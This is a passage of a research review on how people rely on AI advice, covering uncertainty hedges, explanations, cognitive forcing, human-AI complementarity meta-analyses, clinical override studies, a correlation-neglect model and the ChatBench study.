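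| What people saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with general hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |

First-person hedges helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones, even though the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so the hedges gave no clue about which were wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to look for answers elsewhere. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the web for 34% of the questions with hedged answers and 23% of the others.

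People without the AI searched for 93% of the questions, which probably explains why they did so much better on the ones the AI got wrong. Over all eight questions, they were right 74% of the time, about the same as people who saw first-person hedges (73%) and well above those who saw no hedges (64%). However, people who saw the first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future.

More detailed uncertainty displays don't necessarily work better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, others saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw uncertain words shaded in red.

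| Uncertainty display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words according to the probability the model gave them raised agreement by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so it didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Word probability is a poor guide to whether a statement is true. A word in a true sentence can have a low probability because a synonym would fit just as well, and the words in a false sentence can all have high probabilities.

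The scores for each step made people check less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and did fewer web searches. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. So people can rely on a display of uncertainty instead of checking, whereas the hedges in Kim and colleagues' study encouraged them to check.

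Warren and colleagues report that in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct answers.

### Explanations that make answers more convincing

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations can make an AI's right and wrong answers equally persuasive, although they are meant to help people compare the AI's reasoning with what they know and notice where it goes wrong. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. Everyone who had an AI saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases. For the law-school questions, they were short arguments written by a researcher, including plausible ones for wrong answers.

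On the beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with confidence scores alone and 88% when the AI's main reasons were highlighted too. Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on the other tasks either. For the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

Bansal and colleagues also presented the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but their overall accuracy didn't improve. They still had to catch the AI's confident mistakes, where they saw only the case for the AI's answer. The comparison group already had calibrated confidence scores and feedback after each question, so the study shows that explanations added little to these, not that explanations are worse than nothing.

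Language models can now write fluent arguments for almost any answer, and in some recent results their explanations did not make people more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0% of questions right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose. Judging by the test statistics, the study had only about 27 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

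According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling which answers were correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

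Some results are more positive. In Haduong and Smith's experiment on fake hotel reviews, explanations written by ChatGPT slightly improved accuracy and appeared to make people better at deciding when to follow the advice. A simpler classifier had judged the reviews, and the researchers asked ChatGPT to justify each verdict, right or wrong. Perhaps people found ChatGPT's arguments for the wrong verdicts less convincing.

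### When checking is cheaper than solving

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offered a way to reconcile such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, arguing that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the expected benefit. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem, and do little otherwise.

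In one study, people solved mazes with an AI that suggested which exit was correct and, in some conditions, highlighted a route. Solving a large maze takes a while, but anyone can quickly check whether a highlighted route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. On hard mazes, these explanations reduced over-reliance. When the explanation was hard to follow, the benefit shrank or disappeared. Larger rewards for being right also reduced over-reliance.

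A simple calculation shows why the cost of checking matters so much. Let *V* be the value of a correct answer, *q* the AI's chance of being right, *p* the person's chance of solving the problem alone, *S* the cost of solving it and *K* the cost of checking the AI's answer. Assume that a check always reveals a mistake, and that the person then solves the problem themselves. Their expected payoffs are

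accept without checking = *qV*

check first = *qV* + (1 − *q*)(*pV* − *S*) − *K*

so checking is worthwhile if *K* is less than (1 − *q*)(*pV* − *S*).

Suppose a correct answer is worth £10, and a person working alone would find it 90% of the time, with £4 worth of effort. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answer is worthwhile only if the check costs less than 0.2 × (9 − 4) = £1. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 25p. Checking a maze solution by tracing its path might cost less than that. Deciding whether an argument about a law-school question is sound can take as much effort as answering the question. As a result, many people will read the argument, find it plausible and accept it.

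By this account, some over-reliance is a sensible way to save effort, and people have less reason to check as AIs improve. But they can still misjudge when checking is worth the effort. Someone who thinks an AI is right 95% of the time, when it is right only 80% of the time, will skip checks that are worth making.

Links to sources let people check an AI's answer, but checking can still take effort. Kim and colleagues' participants opened links on about a third of the questions, but on about two-thirds they said they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. One person assumed the AI was right if the title of a link gave the same answer. Warren and colleagues describe research in which people who checked sources became better at deciding when to rely on the AI, although they still over-relied to some extent. They also cite findings that people engage more with sources when the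 interface shows the relevant evidence beside the answer instead of making them follow a link. None of this helps if the source doesn't support the answer or doesn't exist, and chatbots have produced citations with both problems.

Contradictions within an answer are even easier to check. A chatbot might write that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then give the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. A reader can catch the error by noticing that the first figure is about half the second. People accept wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicts itself like this, but most still accept them.

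### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* features make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them in an experiment where 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. One design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked.

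Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so forced reflection may help least those who are reluctant to think a problem through. In Swaroop and colleagues' alien task, however, the people who seemed to gain from answering first were those who over-relied most.

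Over-reliance may also have fallen partly because people were generally reluctant to use the AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts who have worked out their own answer may pay less attention to advice, even when it is good. Kokje and colleagues found no clear overall advantage in answering first.

It might help more to make people reflect on their own ability, since whether they should follow an AI also depends on how likely they are to be right themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to under-rely on AI. It also cites work by Ma and colleagues, who found that people relied on an AI more sensibly when their self-confidence was better calibrated. Showing people their own record on similar questions could improve their judgment without delaying every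 decision.

### Showing advice only when it should help

A system can also take over part of the judgment by showing advice only when the AI is more likely than the person to be right. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Noti and Chen trained a program to do this for predictions about whether defendants would reoffend, and it improved the final decisions. Ma and colleagues found something similar with income predictions.

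How much this helps depends on what people do with the advice they still see. In the earlier 100-question example, the person and the AI disagree on 30 science questions and 10 sport questions. The AI is right on 27 of those science questions and three of those sport questions. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad might follow it in a fixed share of disagreements.

| Advice shown | How often the person follows it | Final score |
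|---|---|---|
| Science and sport | 55% | 71 |
| Science only | 55% | 73.2 |
| Science only | 80% | 79.2 |
| Science only | 100% | 84 |

Hiding the sport advice adds only about two points if the person treats the rest as before. Most of the potential gain comes from following the remaining advice more often, because the AI is usually right about science. The person then reaches the ideal score of 84 without learning to tell good advice from bad, because the system has already filtered out the sport advice.

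Noti and Chen observed a *scarcity effect*, in which people relied more on advice when they saw it less often. This is useful if the system removes the worst advice, but risky if it hides advice at random. Swaroop and colleagues also found the effect in their alien task, which randomly mixed the conditions that determined when people saw advice. Without time pressure, people over-relied more on advice shown with the question if they saw it only some of the time. Under time pressure, the difference was not significant, perhaps because the pressure had already made people more accepting of advice.

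## When does a person with an AI do better than either alone?

In most experiments, people with an AI do better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) showed this by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together, so each could test for complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call "synergy". Most of the AIs were older, specialised systems rather than chatbots.

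The researchers compared different tasks using *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. If scores on a test vary by about 10 points around the average, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of 5 points.

| People with an AI, compared with | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 |
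| The better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 |

Decision tasks involve choosing from a fixed set of options, while creation tasks involve producing open-ended work, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks. Their average gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

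Comparing the pair with whichever does better alone is a little harsh. People often don't know in advance which one that is, and when the two are about equally good, the one that scores higher in an experiment was probably slightly lucky. The average also changed over time. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the same meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

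Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI are also better at deciding when to follow its advice. They illustrate this with two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues that had the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

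Part of this pattern would appear even if people judged advice equally well in both tasks. Suppose that when the AI contradicts them, people follow 60% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They would score about 70% on the reviews, below the AI, and about 83% on the birds, above both. People who make the final decision start from their own accuracy, so when the AI is more accurate than they are, they have to improve more to beat it. But to reach 90% on the birds, they would have to follow about 80% of the correct advice and only 10% of the wrong advice, so Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is probably also right.

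### Later syntheses

Newer AI hasn't removed the average loss. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published an automated successor that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The 420 papers overlap very little with the earlier set, but the results are similar. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

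The second figure rests on much less evidence than the first, since only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments, so it doesn't show that the problem has worsened since 2024. The averages also mix accuracy with speed and creative quality, which are different kinds of benefit.

Experiments that divided the work, for example by giving people and the AI different subtasks, had better results on both comparisons. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had fixed such a division in advance, too few to learn much from. The newer finding is tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

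Another possible reason for the losses is that participants rarely have a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had about 30 questions, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback.

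When people saw explanations but got no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people got both, the pair seemed to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), although plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. People may need to see which explanations accompanied wrong answers before they can use explanations to spot mistakes. However, none of these studies varied feedback experimentally, and the positive estimate comes from only 24 results.

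### Why a stronger AI is hard to beat

A simple count shows what a person must do to beat an AI. Call it an *override* when someone keeps their own answer although the AI disagrees. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, then

team accuracy − AI-alone accuracy = share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides

Here a right override means that the person was right and the AI wrong, and a wrong override means the reverse. In the earlier 100-question example, the person made 6 right overrides and 12 wrong ones, so they scored 74, compared with 80 for the AI alone. To beat the AI, they would have needed to be right in more than half of their overrides.

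In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a version of this rule and apply it to seven clinical studies, all of which used the answer-first design. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
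| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflamed bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

The clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone in the three studies where the clinicians were at least as accurate as the AI, but in none of the four where the AI was more accurate. Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

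The reported counts suggest that clinicians in the four studies where the AI was stronger overrode it too freely, rather than deferring to it too much. They kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, even though the AI was right in 56% to 68% of those disagreements.

Clinicians had some sense of when to keep their own answer. In the study on bleeding, they were right in 32% of all disagreements with the AI and in 39% of those where they kept their answer. That was better than choosing at random which answers to keep, but still well below half.

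The two largest gains came from the only two studies that used a real AI. The other five simulated one, and a simulated AI's errors may not follow a pattern that a clinician could recognise. The results might therefore understate how well clinicians can correct real systems. However, in both studies with a real AI, the clinicians were also more accurate than the AI.

### Two ways to use AI in radiology

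Whether AI helps may depend as much on the workflow as on the software. In an experiment reported in *Combining human expertise with artificial intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists diagnosed X-ray images with and without an AI's predictions. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment as evidence that such predictions may not improve expert diagnosis. Each radiologist had to weigh the AI's prediction against their own judgment, as in most of the experiments above.

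A randomized Swedish trial of breast cancer screening in 105,915 women used AI differently and had a better result. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and also helped them detect cancers.

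| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first two rows are from the medical reference service Epocrates, and the third is from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload.

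Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. The figures imply that screening caught about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 1.4. Cancers that appeared between screenings were only 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI (about 82 cases against 93), a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have become dangerous.

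The trial is good evidence for the new procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show complementarity. No group had the AI read the scans alone, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. It also can't separate the benefit of sending the right scans to a second reader from that of pointing out suspicious areas. Sending scans to one reader or two doesn't require a radiologist to judge how far to trust the AI, which may partly explain the better result. But X-ray diagnosis and mammography are different tasks, and a fair comparison would test both workflows on the same scans.

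### A model of overlapping evidence

An AI's opinion is less useful to a person if it rests on evidence the person already has. A doctor who suspects a tumour from a shadow on a scan may feel doubly sure when the AI flags one too, even if the AI was responding to the same shadow. Treating such opinions as independent is called *correlation neglect*. Kong and colleagues built a model to show when this neglect makes people worse off.

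The model covers yes-or-no questions where both answers are equally likely at the start. The person and the AI each have a number of clues, and some clues belong to both. Four quantities matter:

- *Capability* is how informative someone's clues are in total. Call the person's capability *h* and the AI's *a*.
- *Overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
- *Awareness*, α, is how much of that overlap the person allows for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
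- *Trust*, β, is how much weight the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means no discount. This is closer to reliance than to trust as an attitude.

Each side's clues add up to a score, which is positive if they favour "yes" and negative if they favour "no". (Technically, it is the logarithm of how many times likelier the clues are if the answer is "yes".) The person answers "yes" if

*u* × own score + *v* × AI's score > 0

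with the weights

*u* = (*h* − *a*αλ) / (*h* − *a*α²λ²)

*v* = β × *h*(1 − αλ) / (*h* − *a*α²λ²)

Someone who is fully aware of the overlap and has a β of 1 uses the best possible weights. Someone who ignores the overlap has a *u* of 1 and a *v* of β, however much evidence the two share. The chance of a correct answer is

team accuracy = Φ[(*uh* + *va*) / √(2(*u*²*h* + *v*²*a* + 2*uva*λ))]

where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into a proportion, the reverse of *z* in signal detection. For the person alone it is Φ(√(*h*/2)), and for the AI alone Φ(√(*a*/2)).

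Suppose the person has 50 equally useful clues and the AI has 20, of which the person already has 18. If the person's capability is 1, the AI's is 0.4 and the overlap is 0.9. A person who ignores the overlap and gives the AI full weight has *u* = *v* = 1, so

team accuracy = Φ[1.4 / √(2 × (1 + 0.4 + 0.72))] = Φ(0.68) = 75.2%

The person alone would score Φ(0.707), or 76.0%, and the AI alone 67.3%. With the AI, the person does slightly worse than alone, because they count 18 clues twice and gain only two new ones. Even someone who used the ideal weights would gain only about 0.1 percentage points.

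### Where the team, the person or the AI is best

For people who ignore the overlap, Kong and colleagues calculate how capable the AI must be to help them, and how capable it must be to outperform them even when they use it:

the AI starts to help at *a* = *h* × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

the AI alone is better above *a* = *h* × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

Below the first threshold, the person alone does best. Between the two thresholds, the person and the AI do best together, and above the second, the AI alone does best. If the first threshold is zero or negative, even a weak AI helps.

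The table shows these thresholds as the AI's own accuracy, for a person who is right 76.0% of the time. Kong and colleagues estimate the lower β, 0.285, from real users.

| Overlap | β | Person alone is best if the AI scores below | AI alone is best if it scores above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| 10% | 0.285 | – | 83.3% |
| 50% | 1 | – | 81.6% |
| 50% | 0.285 | – | 78.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 73.6% | 76.8% |
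| 90% | 0.285 | 65.0% | 76.4% |

When a person and an AI share little evidence, a person who uses the AI's advice fully can do better than the AI alone, even if the AI is far more accurate than they are. When they share most of their evidence, the team does better than either alone only if the two are about equally accurate. A person who discounts the AI's advice is safer with a weak AI that has mostly the same evidence, but gains less from a strong one. Telling people to trust an AI more could therefore help or hurt, depending on the AI.

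Double-counting could cause only a small loss, though, at most about 1.3 points for the person in the table if they gave the AI's advice full weight and the AI had no new evidence. Much larger losses in experiments, such as those from chatbots instructed to give wrong answers, must have another cause. In the model, the AI honestly conveys how strong its evidence is, whereas those chatbots argued confidently for wrong answers.

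### How much weight people gave GPT-4o

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a 2025 dataset of online workers answering multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. They used 2,199 cases in which workers answered first on their own and then with either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
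| Workers with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Change in accuracy under a simulated rule for choosing between the answers | +2.6 points | −1.4 points |

Workers with GPT-4o were significantly less accurate than GPT-4o alone, while workers with Llama did about as well as Llama alone. GPT-4o was right and the worker's final answer wrong 89 times, and the reverse happened 51 times. With Llama, only Llama was right 66 times and only the worker was right 74 times.

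According to the statistical model, people gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight (β = 0.285). They still followed GPT-4o in about 70% of disagreements, because its evidence was often strong enough to outweigh their own even at that reduced weight. Workers who called themselves very confident were right 79% of the time, which corresponds to a score of about 1.3. When the AI gets a question right in every attempt, the researchers set its score at 5.3, and a quarter of that is still enough to change such a worker's mind. When the AI gets the question right 90% of the time, its score is 2.2. The worker should then switch, but a quarter of 2.2 isn't enough to change their mind.

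The estimate probably exaggerates how wrongly people behaved. The researchers measured the AI's evidence by asking it each question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. The workers saw only one conversation, so they couldn't tell a question GPT-4o always gets right from one it gets right 60% of the time. It made sense for them to treat its answers more cautiously than someone with that information would.

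The simulated rule had that information. It compared the worker's confidence with the AI's accuracy on the question and chose the answer more likely to be right. For GPT-4o, it followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and scored 87.7%, slightly below the AI alone. For Llama, it did worse than the workers, who could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. With this weaker model, that seems to have been worth more than knowing how often the AI gets the question right. Telling workers to follow the AI more would therefore have helped those using GPT-4o and probably hurt those using Llama.

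The data are much less informative about correlation neglect. Two estimation methods give different values for awareness (0.3 and 1) and for overlap. The method Kong and colleagues prefer gives an overlap of 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, while the other gives 48% and 37%. At any of these levels, the model predicts that even a weak AI would help people with a β of 0.285, so ChatBench doesn't test the model's most striking prediction, that an AI can make people perform worse by repeating what they know. Mathematics had the highest overlap, at about 20%, and moral reasoning had almost none.

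### What the model simplifies

The ChatBench questions had four options, but the model allows only two and assumes both are equally likely. Its formula would give GPT-4o an accuracy of 84% instead of 88.4%, so Kong and colleagues report measured accuracies and use the model only to interpret them. They also show that when one answer is much more common than the other, the team outperforms both the person and the AI alone in a narrower range of cases. This matters for cancer screening, where nearly every scan is healthy.

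In the model, evidence consists of many small, normally distributed clues that people add up with fixed weights. A real person may ignore most of the AI's answer and then change their mind because of one sentence in it. Everyone in the model has the same awareness and the same β, and no one learns from mistakes, runs out of time or finds some answers easier to check than others. The model's "ideal" weights are ideal only for combining two overall scores. Someone who could see each of the AI's clues separately could leave out the ones they already had.

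Another theoretical paper, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), also considers how correlated the person's and the AI's errors are, and adds a measure of how well confidence tracks accuracy. Kong and colleagues leave out this measure, but the clinical studies suggest that it matters, since clinicians differed greatly in how often their overrides were right.

### What happens as AIs improve

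*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that when an AI is already better than people at a decision task, human input has repeatedly made results worse unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. Kong and colleagues' model shows how human input could start to make results worse as an AI improves, even if people's behaviour stays the same.

Suppose a question has 100 possible clues, of which the person knows 50, and the AI learns more of them at random. The overlap, meaning the share of the AI's clues that the person also knows, stays at about 50%. But as the AI learns more of the person's clues, the person has less to add. The table uses the model's formula, with a β of 0.285 and no awareness of overlap for the typical user.

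| Clues the AI has | Clues only the person has | AI alone | Typical user with the AI | Ideal user with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 67.3% | 76.9% | 77.2% |
| 50 | 25 | 76.0% | 78.2% | 79.3% |
| 80 | 10 | 81.4% | 79.3% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 84.1% | 80.1% | 84.1% |

The typical user's accuracy with the AI rises throughout, so a study that compared people only with and without the AI would report a growing benefit. But the typical user starts out more accurate than the AI alone and ends up less accurate than it. Even an ideal user adds only half a point to the AI's accuracy by the third row, and nothing by the last.

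The same shift makes each override harder to justify. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in 63% of their disagreements. To beat the AI, the person must then be at least 1.7 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. That ratio rises to about 4 if the AI is right 90% of the time, and to about 42 if it is right 99% of the time. In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, where people judged advice fairly well, the ratio was only about 2. A person with that ratio would do better than the 80% AI alone, but worse than either of the more accurate AIs alone.

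These figures apply when people override the AI because they reached a different answer, but not when they know a decisive fact that the AI lacks. Researchers call the second kind "broken leg" cases, after an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula might correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Tuesday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Similarly, a doctor may know that a patient has stopped taking the medicine listed in the file, which is a reason to override even a usually accurate AI. An unusual case isn't enough by itself, though. According to *Confirmation bias*, Liu and colleagues found in 2021 that people with an AI couldn't beat the AI alone on examples unlike its training data.

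People's judgments can also improve a decision when people don't have the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Groups that combined diagnoses from several people and several AIs were more accurate than groups of only people or only AIs, because people and AIs made different mistakes. So a person can have useful information and still be bad at judging when it should outweigh the AI's. A fixed rule for combining opinions avoids that problem, but it works only while the person's errors differ enough from the AI's, and it should give the person less weight as the AI improves.

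A more capable AI might also be better at deciding when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) paired AI models with people in a maze, each controlling one figure. On each turn, the model either moved its own figure or passed the move to the person, and the team won when either figure reached the target. GPT 5.6 Sol, Qwen 3.8 27B and Command A+, which nearly always solved the mazes alone, passed the first move to the person about 80% of the time when the person's figure was closer to the target, and almost never otherwise. Command R, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, didn't make this distinction.

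The only human players were four of the researchers, and the models had the exact positions of both figures. By contrast, an AI reading a scan doesn't have what the patient told the doctor. Unless the doctor passes that information on, only the doctor can recognise when it calls for overriding the AI. Knowing that the patient has stopped taking the medicine is a much better reason to override the AI than simply disagreeing with its answer.

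## Do benchmark scores predict how well people do with an AI?

A benchmark score is only a rough guide to how well people will do with an AI, and it can greatly exaggerate the difference between a strong AI and a weak one. In a static benchmark, the AI receives complete questions in fixed wording, and its answers are scored as given. Someone using a chatbot has to word the question themselves and may leave out a fact the AI needs. They also have to spot its mistakes and decide when to stop asking, and they may get better at all of this with practice. In most experiments on reliance, participants don't write the questions, because the researchers simply show them the AI's answer.

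In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) argued early on for testing how people and models work together. They had people use four language models on five tasks. Three of the models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci), and the fourth was AI21 Labs' Jumbo. In one task, 342 online workers took a multiple-choice quiz with one of the models available on half of the questions. Users of TextDavinci got 69% right with its help, compared with 48–54% for users of the other models.

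But the models' ranking sometimes changed when people used them. On nutrition, TextBabbage scored worst of the four models on its own, yet its users tied for best. On US foreign policy, Jumbo scored worst on its own and Davinci best, yet people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals were in the minority, and with only six questions per subject, one or two odd questions could have caused them.

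How people used and rated the models is better evidence for the argument, because a test with fixed prompts can't measure either. As the quiz went on, people phrased fewer of their prompts as questions and included the answer options more often. One person found that starting a sentence with "cancer is caused by" worked better than asking what causes cancer. In a crossword task, some people stopped consulting the AI after it gave wrong answers, while others turned to it only when they were stuck. Participants rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five crosswords, although its users were significantly more accurate on only one.

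### ChatBench

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) made the same comparison on a much larger scale. They took 396 questions on mathematics (at three levels), physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. They tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b on every question 50 times with each of several scoring methods. *Letter-only* scoring, which many leaderboards use, requires the AI to reply with a single letter. *Free-text* scoring allows a reply in any form, and GPT-4o then extracts the answer from it.

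In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with one of the two models, earning 10 cents per correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. On the nine chatbot questions, some workers followed an answer-first procedure, and the others went straight to the chatbot (the direct condition). The main study and two pilot studies together produced 7,336 conversations.

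| Subject and model | People alone | AI alone, letter only | AI alone, free text | People with AI, direct | People with AI, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| High-school maths, GPT-4o | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| College maths, GPT-4o | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
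| Elementary maths, Llama | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| High-school maths, Llama | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
| College maths, Llama | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Physics, Llama | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% | 74% |

On average, the letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the AI by 21 percentage points, and the free-text scores differed by 10. The letter-only scores were especially far off in mathematics, presumably because an AI that must reply with one letter can't write out its working.

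GPT-4o alone beat Llama alone by about 25 points in free text. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points in the direct condition and 5 in the answer-first condition. GPT-4o's users did at least as well as Llama's in every subject, so the benchmark ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated GPT-4o's advantage for users. This matters when deciding whether a large model is worth its cost if a small one could run on the user's own device. In a pilot with 100 people, accuracy with GPT-4o and with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini did not differ significantly, but a pilot that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

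Predictions for single questions were worse. The correlation between the AI's free-text accuracy on a question and the accuracy of people using it was about 0.45, so the AI's score accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. If people had just submitted the answers the AI gives on its own, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94. Adding people's unaided accuracy on each question as a predictor raised the observed correlation to 0.55 in the answer-first condition and 0.63 in the direct one. Knowing how well a person and the AI each do alone is therefore not enough to reliably predict how they will do together.

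### How people make an AI's answers worse or better

People got worse answers from a strong AI mostly because they asked it something different from the original question. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user of GPT-4o ended up wrong on a question that GPT-4o alone had answered correctly all 50 times. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Often the person had asked a related question or left out information that a maths problem needed.

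So in about two-thirds of these errors, the person had no correct answer to accept or reject. Better judgment of advice could have prevented them only if it also led people to ask again. Kong and colleagues estimated from the same dataset that people gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its ideal weight. That estimate is harder to interpret because some of those people had probably never seen the right answer.

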